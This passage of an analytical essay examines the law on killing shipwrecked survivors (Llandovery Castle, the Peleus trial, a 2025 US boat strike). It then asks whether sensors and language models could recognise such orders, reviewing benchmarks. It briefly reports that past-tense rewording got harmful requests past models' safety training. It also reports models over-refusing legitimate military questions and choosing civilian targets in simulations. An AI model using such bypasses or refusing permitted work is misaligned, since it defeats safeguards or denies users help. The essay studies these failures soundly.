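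American doctrine gives officials slightly more support. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* protects the shipwrecked as hors de combat only if they are "wholly disabled from fighting", and the Navy's handbook excludes troops heading ashore in a seaborne attack. But the handbook protects even those troops if they are clearly in distress, and the two unarmed men on the capsized hull were plainly in distress.

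### Danger, time and alternatives

Eck could point to a real danger to his own boat and crew. Nobody has suggested that the two survivors or their wreck endangered the plane above them or the officers in North Carolina. The "threat" that Hegseth spoke of was the cocaine reaching its buyers, so Bradley could have pleaded only the needs of the mission. Stevenson, the judge advocate in Hamburg, made a reservation about killing to save one's own life, but it does not cover an attacker whose life is not at risk.

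Stevenson had observed that a sailor cannot ask a professor of international law about a command, but Bradley had a lawyer available and consulted her. Forty-one minutes was enough time to do so, although it is less than Patzig or Eck took. Just Security also cites a commentary on the Second Geneva Convention under which forces attacking a small vessel with few people aboard must notice when someone stops fighting, because they are able to. Live video makes that duty easier to meet.

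The Americans also had better alternatives than Eck did. According to the ICRC's extract from the case, Eck told the court that he could not take the survivors aboard, so his realistic choice was between shooting and leaving. The United States had ships and aircraft across the region and could have sent for the Coast Guard, as it did in June 2026 after one strike left two survivors and another left six. Such rescues are unreliable, and Toropin reports that the Coast Guard gave up the first search after a day without finding anyone. American law nevertheless expects the attempt. In 1988 the Navy court-martialled the captain of the USS *Dubuque*, who had not fired on anyone, for giving too little help to 80 Vietnamese refugees adrift in the South China Sea.

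### Whether there was an armed conflict

Both U-boats were fighting in declared wars. The administration has told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict", a war with a non-state group, and it applies this label to 24 organisations in Latin America. To decide whether such a conflict exists, international tribunals look for an organised group and intense violence. Being organised includes being able to speak with one voice and agree to a ceasefire. Another Just Security article on the operation lists the signs of intensity that judges consider, such as the seriousness of attacks, their spread over time and territory, and whether the Security Council has taken an interest.

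Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* argues that the cartels fail both tests because they are not organised armed groups in the legal sense and were not exchanging fire with American forces on 2 September. President Trump has answered that the strikes are needed to stop drugs that kill Americans. Drugs cause real harm, but selling them is not an armed attack. Saul also rejected the idea that listing a group as terrorist creates a right to use military force against its members.

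If there was no war, even the first missile needs a different legal justification. Governments may then use lethal force only as police may, broadly when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life. Crews cannot be killed as enemy fighters, and their cargo cannot be a military objective, so the deaths of people near it cannot be incidental to a lawful attack. Suspicion is also a poor basis for killing, since 21% of the vessels that the Coast Guard stopped off Venezuela between September 2024 and early October 2025 carried no drugs. A separate Just Security article describes a wrongful-death suit that uses this reasoning to challenge a Caribbean strike as an extrajudicial killing.

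If there was no armed conflict, the second strike could not have been a "war crime", as it is usually called. Campbell reports that Saul found it was murder. The Leipzig judgment would still be relevant, because the court treated the killing as ordinary homicide unless the war permitted it, and needed international law only to show that it did not. In peacetime no such permission exists, so the same reasoning leads to homicide more directly. The Associated Press reported that legal experts agreed that killing the survivors would have been a crime whether or not there was an armed conflict.

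### The manual's example and the people who fired

The *Law of War Manual*, which *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes as authoritative legal guidance, covers this situation almost exactly. Section 18.3.2.1 requires subordinates to refuse orders that are clearly illegal or that they know to be illegal, and gives the example that "orders to fire upon the shipwrecked would be clearly illegal". The section cites and quotes the *Llandovery Castle* judgment as precedent. The convictions in that case were later quashed, but the manual relies on the judgment's reasoning.

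The section also follows Leipzig in not requiring subordinates to screen orders for questionable points of law. They may presume that an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. American courts-martial apply a similar test. In the case of William Calley, the officer convicted over the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, the Court of Military Appeals asked whether a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known the order was unlawful. It added that a soldier must respond "not as a machine, but as a person".

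Commentators have also relied on the *Peleus* trial, sometimes overstating what it decided. The Wire cited it to argue that those who authorised and carried out the second strike bear responsibility for a war crime. Just Security wrote that the case "flatly rejected" the claim that survivors could be targeted because they might be able to signal. But the court gave no reasons for its decision, and Eck's point about signalling concerned equipment on the rafts. The trial is more reliable as legal authority for Stevenson's advice on obedience to orders, which Just Security quotes at length.

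That advice bears most directly on whoever launched the second missile. Hegseth and Bradley have described what commanders knew, but their accounts don't settle what the crew could see or what their superiors told them. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force special operator who helped coordinate thousands of strikes, told Campbell that intelligence staff, controllers, commanders and lawyers may all take part in a planned strike, and that any of them can object. But a door gunner may know only that the target is some kind of drug trafficker, according to an Air Force special operations veteran, presumably Bryant, quoted under the article's headline.

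If the crew heard that the target was a drifting hull full of cocaine and that a lawyer had cleared the shot, they would have had something like Neumann's excuse for torpedoing the *Dover Castle*, a legal theory from their superiors that they could not easily check. If they could also see two men waving from the hull, that excuse would be much weaker, because they had already been told in the manual that an order to fire on such people was unlawful.

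## Whether sensors and image recognition would show the survivors

Admiral Bradley's staff could see the two survivors of the September 2025 strike on live video, but Eck told the court in Hamburg that he could see nobody on the rafts. A machine can recognise an order to fire on survivors as unlawful only if it has some evidence that survivors are there. Cameras and other sensors often miss them, especially at night, but a recent sinking is also evidence that there may be survivors.

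### What a system would have to detect

To protect the shipwrecked, a weapon system would have to establish that there are people ahead, that they are in peril on the water, that they are doing nothing hostile, and that its fire would hit them or whatever is keeping them afloat.

Finding people in an image is a form of object detection. A neural network draws boxes around the things it has learned to find, each with a label and a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold, and the system reports only the boxes that score above it. With a lower threshold, the system finds more people but also mistakes more waves and driftwood for people.

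Peril is harder to detect from a bounding box, since a man clinging to a plank and a man resting on a surfboard may look alike from above. To rule out a hostile act, the system has to watch what people do over time. Working out who is in the line of fire is mostly geometry, and a weapon that can aim already has the measurements. But they protect nobody unless the system connects a raft with the people on it. If it recognises only "person" and "debris", and the men are lying out of sight in the hollow of a raft, it would treat Eck's order as an order to clear debris.

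### How sensors find people at sea, and why they miss them

Little more than a swimmer's head shows above the water, and the next wave may cover it. Foam, glare and floating wreckage produce shapes of about the same size in a camera image. In the dark a camera needs a longer exposure to collect enough light, and the camera and the swimmer both move during the exposure, which blurs the head into the surrounding water.

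Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work without light. But water blocks this radiation, so only the parts of a body above the surface show up. Wet hair and clothing cool towards the temperature of the sea, which reduces the contrast. *A High-Performance Thermal Infrared Object Detection Framework with Centralized Regulation* (2025) notes that temperature variations in the background can also interfere with detection. *Revealing Imaging Characteristics of Thermal Wakes from Underwater Vehicles Without Cooling-Water Discharge* (2026), which concerns a different kind of target, reports that limited camera sensitivity, atmospheric absorption and turbulence can make an infrared image differ considerably from the real pattern of heat.

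A detector also finds only what its makers trained it to find. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) describes a competition in thermal detection, held because ordinary cameras perform poorly at night. The images came from German, British and Dutch waters and had two labels, "vessel" and "navigational object". A system trained only on those labels, which are sensible for avoiding collisions, has no category for a swimmer, however clearly he shows up.

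Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it works as well at night as by day. Sea waves also return echoes, called sea clutter, which can easily hide a person's head or a low wooden raft. A clear echo gives a position and a rough size but does not show whether anyone is aboard.

None of these sensors would have picked up the shouts and whistles that Eck heard before he opened fire. A microphone might have.

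### How well current detectors perform

Ning and Vandewalle (2026) report the most relevant recent test in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, using drone footage from a public collection for research on man-overboard rescue. The test set had 843 images from five recordings, with 835 appearances of people in the water or on boats and boards. Nearly half the images had nobody in them, so the test also measured false alarms. In one typical scene, a person filled about 23 by 26 pixels of a frame 1,920 pixels wide, and only about 8 by 9 after the image was shrunk to the size the detectors used.

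They compared two ordinary image detectors with one designed for an event camera, a sensor that reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking whole pictures. An event camera should therefore suffer much less from blur. The table gives recall, the share of people each detector found, and precision, the share of its detections that were people.

| Detector | Recall, original footage | Recall, blurred footage | Precision, blurred footage |
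|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (ordinary images) | 32% | 22% | 51% |
| RT-DETR-R18 (ordinary images) | 38% | 30% | 31% |
| RVT-T (event camera) | 37% | 37% | 49% |

Even on the original footage, each detector missed more than six in ten people. On blurred footage, the best detector still raised about one false alarm for every person it found.

The event camera's figure does not change with blur because Ning and Vandewalle simulated its signals from the original, sharp video and reused the results. A real event camera might do worse at night, especially because moving water also triggers it. They imitated low light by cutting each pixel's brightness to a quarter, which leaves out most of the noise that real cameras add in the dark. But the models were fairly small and trained from scratch so that they could run on a drone, and a larger system would probably find more people. The results are therefore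 useful for judging the limits of a small onboard computer, but they don't show how well the best possible system would do.

Performance can also drop sharply in a new place. Venkat (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, tested detectors for search drones, though not at sea. In one comparison, keeping whole blocks of recordings out of the training data cut recall from 32.7% to 12.3% at the same target for false alarms. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so training on some of them makes a test on the rest too easy. A standard detector found 54.5% of people, against 10.4% for a tiny one. But when Venkat set the standard detector's threshold at one location and used it at others, it produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

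Recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7% when a second model on the ground rescored the 16 most promising parts of each image. A rescue drone can send those parts over a radio link, but a submarine trying to stay hidden would not want to transmit anything.

A rescue team can tolerate false alarms because each one requires only a second look. A weapon that must hold fire whenever it detects a person could also use a low detection threshold, but each false alarm might then prevent it from attacking a lawful target. Its owners would have a military reason to raise the threshold, and each increase would cause the weapon to miss more real survivors.

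### When a system misses everyone at once

A recall of 60% sounds adequate if there are ten people in the water, because the system needs to detect only one of them to have a reason not to fire. If it detects each person with probability 0.6, and the detections are independent, the chance of missing all ten is 0.4^10, or about one in ten thousand.

But people in the same patch of sea share the same darkness, waves and camera. Suppose the system finds everyone on 60% of nights and no one on the other 40%. Each person's chance of detection is still 0.6, but the chance of missing all ten is 0.4, about four thousand times as high as it would be if each detection were independent.

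Real conditions lie between these extremes. Let *d* be the probability that something hides the whole group, and *p* the probability of detecting each person when nothing does. The chance of missing all ten is then *d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)¹⁰. If *d* is 0.3 and *p* is 0.86, the average detection rate is again about 0.6, and the chance of missing everyone is almost exactly 0.3. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, because the second term is tiny. Similarly, taking ten pictures of one person helps little if all ten are equally dark.

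Ning and Vandewalle found such a failure on one of their five recordings, where all three detectors scored close to zero on the standard measure of accuracy. Five recordings are too few to estimate how often this happens. All three detectors also depended on the same original video, so a separate thermal camera might have detected the people they missed. Still, the result shows that an average score can hide a scene in which the detectors miss nearly everyone, and that running a second detector on the same footage may not prevent this.

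### An empty picture after a recent sinking

If Eck really saw nobody on the rafts, a camera in the conning tower could also have shown nobody, and a system that relied on it would then have reported no people in the line of fire.

The chance that there are survivors after an empty picture depends on how likely they were beforehand. Suppose the chance of survivors is *s* before anyone looks, and the chance that the sensor misses all of them is *m*. If the sensor never raises false alarms, the chance of survivors after an empty picture is *sm* / (*sm* + 1 − *s*). The table applies this formula to ten possible survivors, using the two values of *m* from the example above.

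| Chance of survivors before looking | After an empty picture, independent misses | After an empty picture, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | 29% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% |

A freighter with a crew of at least 35 had just sunk, and its rafts were floating at the scene. The chance that someone was alive nearby seems higher than 95%, even without counting the voices and the man whom Eck's engineer had questioned. An image showing no people should therefore hardly have changed anyone's mind. The law supports the same conclusion, since Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects people whom an attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight, and a submarine crew that has just sunk a ship knows those circumstances well.

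Rescue planners already infer from an accident that there are people to search for. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (2026) describes a drone that predicts where a person known to have fallen overboard may have drifted, then searches that area. The paper reports a success rate above 80% even when the drone starts 20 minutes late, although large-scale field tests are still to come. If the drone's images show no one, it uses that result only to decide where to search next.

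A weapon could follow the same logic if it kept a record of recent sinkings and treated the rafts and wreckage around them as occupied until it had good evidence that they were not. This would not require a better camera, but it would fail if one system sank the ship and another, without access to the first system's record, found the debris the next day.

### Robert Sparrow on machines and surrender

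Detecting a person doesn't settle whether the law allows an attack on him, because he may be an enemy who is still fighting. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Sparrow (2015) gave the first detailed account of why it would be hard for machines to recognise when an enemy has surrendered.

Sparrow accepts that a machine may learn to identify enemy soldiers, for instance by looking for body heat close to a radar reflection typical of a rifle. But to recognise surrender, it has to detect actions such as dropping weapons and raising hands, and these signals vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow therefore argues that recognising surrender means recognising intentions. The soldier must intend to stop fighting, to show the enemy this, and to make it so plain that the enemy could not reasonably miss it.

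The enemy may also feign surrender in order to attack, which the law forbids as perfidy. This would easily fool a machine that treats every raised hand as surrender, but programming it to treat them all as suspect would lead it to kill people who are really surrendering.

Sparrow sets out three standards a machine might have to meet: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. He does not choose between them, but in 2015 he thought that meeting even the lowest might take decades. Image recognition has improved so much since then that this forecast may prove too pessimistic. His point about context holds up better, because seeing a raised hand more clearly is not enough to establish what the gesture means.

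Sparrow also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash". A torpedo may run for up to 40 minutes, and if the target surrenders in that time, its destruction is a tragedy, but the person who fired has not committed a crime. An underwater drone that hunts warships across a wide area for weeks is different, because no human has checked whether the ship it selects has surrendered. He adds that the risk does not keep growing with time, since someone will normally take surrendered troops into custody. That is much less true of the shipwrecked, since the last men from the *Peleus* drifted for 38 days, and a drone that sinks ships would keep adding survivors to the area it patrols.

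### The comparison with human soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers make mistakes too. Trabucco, in *Beyond the Ban*, compares how well humans and machines can comply with the law of war. Sparrow attributes the lowest of his three standards to the roboticist Ronald Arkin. If a machine kills fewer surrendering soldiers than a human would, replacing the human saves lives. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the objection that machines cannot identify people who are surrendering or out of the fight. It admits that current systems have real limitations but regards them as a step towards less brutal warfare.

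The argument is strong where soldiers kill out of fear or because they misread a gesture. It does not fit the two submarine cases well, because the crews knew that people were there. A machine would have had to act on that knowledge better than the men of U-852 did, and comparing error rates in recognition would not measure this.

Sparrow considers requiring a human to approve each attack, but objects that this safeguard fails when communications are down or the battle moves too fast. Speed is not a problem when the targets are people on a raft, who cannot get far and threaten nobody, so a weapon would lose almost nothing by waiting an hour for an answer. But humans gave the orders in 1918, 1944 and 2025, so human approval is a safeguard only against machines that overlook survivors.

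### Why shipwreck is easier to recognise than surrender

A soldier has to communicate his surrender, but people count as shipwrecked because of the situation they are in. If they are in peril on the water, they only have to refrain from fighting. They do not have to raise their hands, understand the enemy's customs or have anyone accept their surrender. Someone holding on to a plank in the mid-Atlantic can do little else, so a machine would need to infer less about his intentions than about those of a soldier standing in a doorway.

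Deception is less of a problem too, though it has happened. During the First World War, British decoy ships had part of the crew row away in pretended panic while gunners stayed hidden aboard. The danger came from the ship, so the trick could no longer work once the ship had sunk.

The rule also gives designers a useful default. Only a hostile act ends the protection, so a system should hold fire unless it finds positive evidence of one. Mistaking an oar for a rifle would still be dangerous, but failing to understand a wave or a shout would not matter much.

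The advantage shrinks when the surroundings are ambiguous. On the *Davisian*, men running aft could have been going to the gun or taking cover. Soldiers rowing towards a beach near Lae might have been survivors or a landing party, and a swimmer in a harbour might be a combat diver. Smith and Cotton watched the same video of the men on the overturned hull in the Caribbean and still disagreed. Their disagreement was about what counts as hostile, so better image recognition would not have settled it.

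Electronic beacons could remove some of the doubt. Sparrow discusses giving military units a signal for surrender, and suggests something similar for ships that have become hospital ships. He worries that armies might come to treat anyone without a working beacon as a target. The *Llandovery Castle* case supports his concern. The torpedo wrecked the ship's wireless and put out its lights, so the people in the boats could not have depended on equipment aboard the ship.

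### The Red Cross position and the states' draft

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reaches a stricter conclusion than Sparrow. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets by matching sensor readings to a general profile, so the person who activates it does not know exactly whom it will strike. A soldier putting down his rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar readings. A lawful target can also become a protected person within seconds. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an army could use such weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using weapons that cannot recognise defenceless people could amount to a denial of quarter, especially in swarms.

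In August 2026 the ICRC turned this into treaty language. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, and to restrict all others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks. The paper mentions wounded, sick and surrendering combatants but not the shipwrecked. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British non-profit Article 36, does list people left defenceless by shipwreck among those hors de combat.

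The two proposals would nevertheless protect survivors well. The first would stop autonomous weapons from targeting swimmers, and the second would stop them from targeting rafts. An autonomous weapon could still attack a warship whose crew were climbing into the lifeboats, because a warship remains military by nature until it sinks.

States have not gone as far. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the expert group that negotiates on these weapons, expressly forbids using them to attack civilians. It does not name people hors de combat, who are covered only by its general requirement to comply with the law of war. The express ban would have covered the merchant seamen of the *Peleus*, but only the general requirement would have covered a warship's crew on the same rafts. The crew would lose no legal protection, but an engineer who used the draft as a checklist might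 test how a weapon treats civilians and forget about shipwrecked sailors.

The group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye insisted on the group's last day that the text creates no new obligations, another UN transcript shows. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a conference of the treaty's members failed to open negotiations in November because Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. The talks will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

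## Whether a language model would recognise the order from its words and context

A language model works from text such as orders, logs and reports. On the night of 13 March 1944, the men of U-852 knew most of the important facts and could have typed them out. The wording of the order would not have helped a model much. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's summary of Eck's evidence, he decided to destroy the rafts and wreckage and ordered his men to open fire on the rafts. The summary does not say that the order mentioned people. Destroying wreckage is normally lawful, so a model could recognise this order as a crime only by connecting it with what had happened that evening.

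### One order with four amounts of information

Suppose an officer gives Eck's order to a language model and asks for advice before anyone carries it out. The officer could include more or less of what the crew knew. The analysis below considers what a careful reader could conclude in each case. It does not report test results.

The officer may type only "destroy all floating debris", which contains none of the three facts that made the shooting unlawful. The order doesn't mention people, so the model cannot tell whether the fire would hit anyone or whether they are fighting. Debris implies that something broke up, but that could have happened weeks ago. Crews also have innocent reasons to sink an empty raft, because it can damage a passing ship or set off a needless search. A model that called this order unlawful would be guessing. A competent adviser would ask where the debris came from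 and whether anyone is on it. An order to destroy "rafts" should prompt those questions sooner than one to destroy "debris", because rafts are made to carry people.

Now the officer adds the log entry for the sinking, with its date and position. The entry doesn't mention survivors, but a steamer has a crew of several dozen, this one sank a few hours ago in mid-Atlantic, and there is no rescue in the log. People are therefore probably in peril nearby, holding on to the objects that the order covers. Nothing suggests that they are hostile. The model still can't be certain, since everyone may have died or rowed away, but it has enough to conclude that the order is probably unlawful unless the rafts are empty. The adviser can now ask more pointedly where the crew is. The model has to compare times and positions to get this far, and it is much more likely to miss the connection if the sinking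 is one line among hundreds and the order arrives in a separate message.

Lenz's notes contain the facts missing from the log. He had questioned a survivor, sent him back to his raft and gone below to write down what the survivors had told him. If the officer attaches those notes, the adviser has all three facts: there are men on the rafts, they have answered questions instead of fighting, and the order is to destroy what keeps them afloat. Calling the target debris then makes no difference. In its teaching questions on the case, the ICRC asks separately about destroying the rafts and firing on the people, and a lawyer should consider both, but hundreds of miles from land either one kills. The order is unlawful unless someone has taken the men off the rafts or one of them has opened fire since Lenz wrote his notes, so the adviser only needs to ask whether either has happened.

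Finally, the officer adds Eck's reasons and Lenz's objection. Eck feared that aircraft would find the rafts and that the rafts might carry signalling equipment. Neither reason changes who is on the rafts or what they are doing. An adviser today would point out that the 1949 Convention has no exception for military need. An adviser in 1944 had to allow for the narrow doubt that Stevenson, the judge advocate in Hamburg, later left open. That adviser could have asked whether the submarine faced any danger it could not avoid by leaving. Eck's order to bring small arms on deck also suggests he expected to find survivors.

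Lenz's objection adds no fact about the rafts either, but it is evidence that an officer with the same information thought the order was wrong. That should make an adviser look again and ask exactly what Lenz objected to. A test based on this example should add Eck's reasons and Lenz's objection separately, because a model that answers correctly when given both may simply have copied Lenz's conclusion. The combined version could also hide a weakness in a model that recognises the crime from the notes but changes its answer when Eck's reasons are added.

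### When the wording gives the crime away

Models refuse most requests that are openly criminal. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 short prompts that asked for help with breaking the law of war, such as a request for the most effective ways to terrorise a population into submission. They based the prompts on the 161 rules in the Red Cross study of customary law. Three other models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

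Refusal is a poor measure of recognition, though. OpenAI's o3-mini refused 99% of the prompts but gave an explanation in only 8% of cases, so its answers don't show whether it had identified a breach of the law or reacted to violent words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave some explanation in 80%, which is better evidence. Adding an instruction that listed forbidden acts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanation rate from 25% to 98%, but a model given the list doesn't have to identify the rule unaided. Mavi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past several models' safety training, apparently because those models were responding partly to the form of the request.

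Sensitivity to words also makes models refuse questions they should answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates as high as 98.2% on legitimate military questions written by American veterans.

The closest thing to a test on survivors at sea is an anecdote. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot site for its staff, which at first offered only a version of Google's Gemini, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. In *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, Wilkins describes a screenshot posted by a Reddit user who had asked about a commander who destroys a suspected drug boat and then orders another missile "to blow up the survivors" clinging to the wreckage. The chatbot called the order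 "unambiguously illegal". An anonymous military source told another news outlet about getting a similar answer.

The answer was right, but the user made the question easy by naming the survivors as the target. The question also closely resembled the example in the Defense Department's manual, which the model may have memorised in training. A harder question would have named the hull and its cocaine as the target, as officials did when they defended the September 2025 strike. Wilkins does not report anyone asking that question.

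Other research also suggests that models depend too much on wording. Tech Policy Press' *Women Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI* reports that models perform measurably worse on the protection of women in conflict when the operational prompt doesn't use that policy field's vocabulary. An order to clear debris likewise contains none of the vocabulary of shipwreck.

### Knowing the rules

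A model could also miss the crime because it does not know the law, though this seems unlikely for the better models. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the American law of war manual, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Three models drafted the questions from passages of these texts, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each question had three options, so guessing would get about a third right. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and some of these refusals came after harmless uses of military terms such as "engage".

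The test measures whether a model can choose the correct rule once someone has raised the issue. One question, for example, gives an expected 15 civilian casualties and asks what limits the attack. Nobody on U-852 framed the problem that way. Johns and colleagues found that models identified facts stated in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, more reliably than they weighed competing values or resolved ambiguity. This is fairly encouraging for the version with Lenz's notes, which states the facts and leaves little to weigh, but less so for the version with only the log, where the model has to infer that there are people at all.

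### Finding the legal problem in a scenario

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the real task because the models had to notice the legal problem themselves. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked each model to act as a commander and write a plan. The legal difficulties included human shields, cultural sites and military targets next to protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists, which three models used to grade the plans by majority vote.

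Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Its plans were lawful in 92.0% of the places where a legal limit applied, and it mentioned 90.4% of the limits. On the same two measures, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 88.5% and 84.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0% and 82.5%. The three large models with downloadable weights respected 75.6% to 82.2% of the limits. Three small models that can run on a laptop respected 31.0% to 38.5%, and sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

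Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because models failed to recognise a limit, not because they recognised it and went ahead. They rely on the correlation between the two scores, which is weaker evidence than they suggest. A poor model will do badly at both tasks, so the scores would correlate across nine models of very different quality whatever caused each violation. Every model also complied more often than it mentioned the limit, by between 1.6 and 8.3 percentage points. Some plans may have been lawful by luck, or the model may have considered the limit without writing it down.

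The low scores of small models matter for a submarine because it may have to run its software on board. Engineers often shrink such models further by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced the numbers from 16 bits to 4, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the other two small models scored 12.0% and 14.5%.

Refusals were again a poor guide to how well a model followed the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often when it answered. The three closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar.

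### Errors in both directions

The most direct evidence on recognition is in an appendix to *WARBENCH*. Li and colleagues tested whether models could grade the plans reliably. They had five models judge whether decisions in 27 scenarios were lawful, and compared the answers with those of human experts. The models judged the same decisions with and without the experts' checklist.

The published figures give each model's overall accuracy and the share of lawful decisions it wrongly flagged. They omit the share of unlawful decisions it passed, but this can be calculated. With 27 cases, the percentages fit only if 13 decisions were lawful and 14 unlawful. Without the checklist, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.8% of the time, which means it made six errors. It wrongly flagged 15.4% of the lawful decisions, or two of 13, so the other four errors were unlawful decisions that it passed.

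| Model | Unlawful passed, no checklist (of 14) | Lawful flagged, no checklist (of 13) | Unlawful passed, with checklist (of 14) | Lawful flagged, with checklist (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| All five | 37% | 20% | 16% | 6% |

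Without the checklist, the models judged more than a third of the unlawful decisions to be lawful and a fifth of the lawful ones to be unlawful. The checklist cut both kinds of error by more than half, so it did not simply make the models more likely to call a decision unlawful. The sample is so small that a single case moves a model's score by about seven points. Many of the decisions also probably depended on proportionality, which is harder to judge than whether an order to fire on people in the water is lawful. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

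The checklist helped because it directed the models to the right issue. On U-852, a list that included the question "is anyone on the object, or depending on it to stay alive?" would have made the order much easier to recognise as unlawful. A lawyer could write that question before the patrol, without knowing which ship the submarine would sink. Asking models to reason in writing before they answered had a smaller effect, raising compliance by an average of 3.8 points in the main *WARBENCH* test. Li and colleagues noticed that models that did this were more likely to mention a target's legal status.

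Older models also chose unlawful targets when nobody had ordered them to. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries at war over several turns. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures do not separate attacks in which a model failed to recognise that the target was civilian from those in which it recognised this and attacked anyway.

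### Whether models ask the missing question

A model given only the order to destroy debris would do best to ask for clarification. Li and colleagues tested something similar by deleting sentences from their scenarios. With 40% of the sentences deleted, Claude Opus 4.6's score for plan quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74, and with 60% deleted it fell to 0.52. Beyond 40%, models generally did not ask for clarification or become more careful, but based their plans on the remaining text. If the text no longer mentioned nearby civilians but still gave troop numbers, the models often just compared the numbers.

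That is discouraging, because a model behaving this way would handle the bare order as a problem of ammunition and range. But the score measured tactics, not legal judgment, and the instructions required a detailed plan. This left little room for questions about where the debris came from, so the result probably understates how often such questions would appear in a model's reply if an officer had requested advice.

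Conflicting reports hurt the models' performance more than missing ones. When Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the tactical information with contradictory reports, Claude's score dropped to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the other. Eck's claim that he saw nobody on the rafts seems to conflict with Lenz's notes in the same way. A model that accepted Eck's report and ignored Lenz's notes would miss the fact that made the order unlawful.

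### The commander's rank and reasons

Eck gave the order as commander, and he gave a reason for it. His position and his reason could each affect a model's judgment, but there is little evidence about either effect.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes conversations in which one model asked another for something it should refuse. Models complied more often in the lower-status role than in the higher-status one. A GPT-5 model judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with it in about 80% of cases. But the requests came from a general safety collection that includes asking for a dirty joke, and the experiment measured whether models complied, not whether they recognised a request as wrong. Lenz recognised the order as wrong and later fired anyway, so a model that obeys a superior more often has not necessarily become worse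 at recognising a crime.

To separate the two, an experiment has to keep the facts the same and change only who is speaking. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) does this for accounting by having a superior challenge a model's audit judgment without offering new evidence. It notes that earlier findings conflict on whether the challenger's standing affects a model's response at all. A military version could give a model Lenz's notes, ask for its assessment, and then have either the commander or a junior sailor reply that there is nobody on the rafts worth worrying about.

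None of these tests isolates the effect of a necessity argument like Eck's, but there is indirect reason for concern. The law flatly prohibits killing shipwrecked survivors, but an argument about saving sixty men on a submarine makes the case look like a balance between two groups of lives. Johns and colleagues found models less reliable at weighing competing values, and disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations in *WARBENCH*, more than any other category. A model could state the rule about the shipwrecked correctly and still misjudge Eck's order by treating it as a question of proportion.

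### What a test on survivors would need

None of these studies reports results for orders to fire on survivors at sea. The customary rules that Mavi and colleagues used protect people left defenceless by shipwreck, so a prompt or two may concern them, but the paper gives no separate score for that rule. Johns and colleagues used the American manual that contains the example, but they reviewed their questions by hand to avoid violence, so a question about shooting people in the water is less likely. *WARBENCH* uses only scenarios from after the Second World War, so it includes neither submarine case, and its list of legal dilemmas does not include shipwreck.

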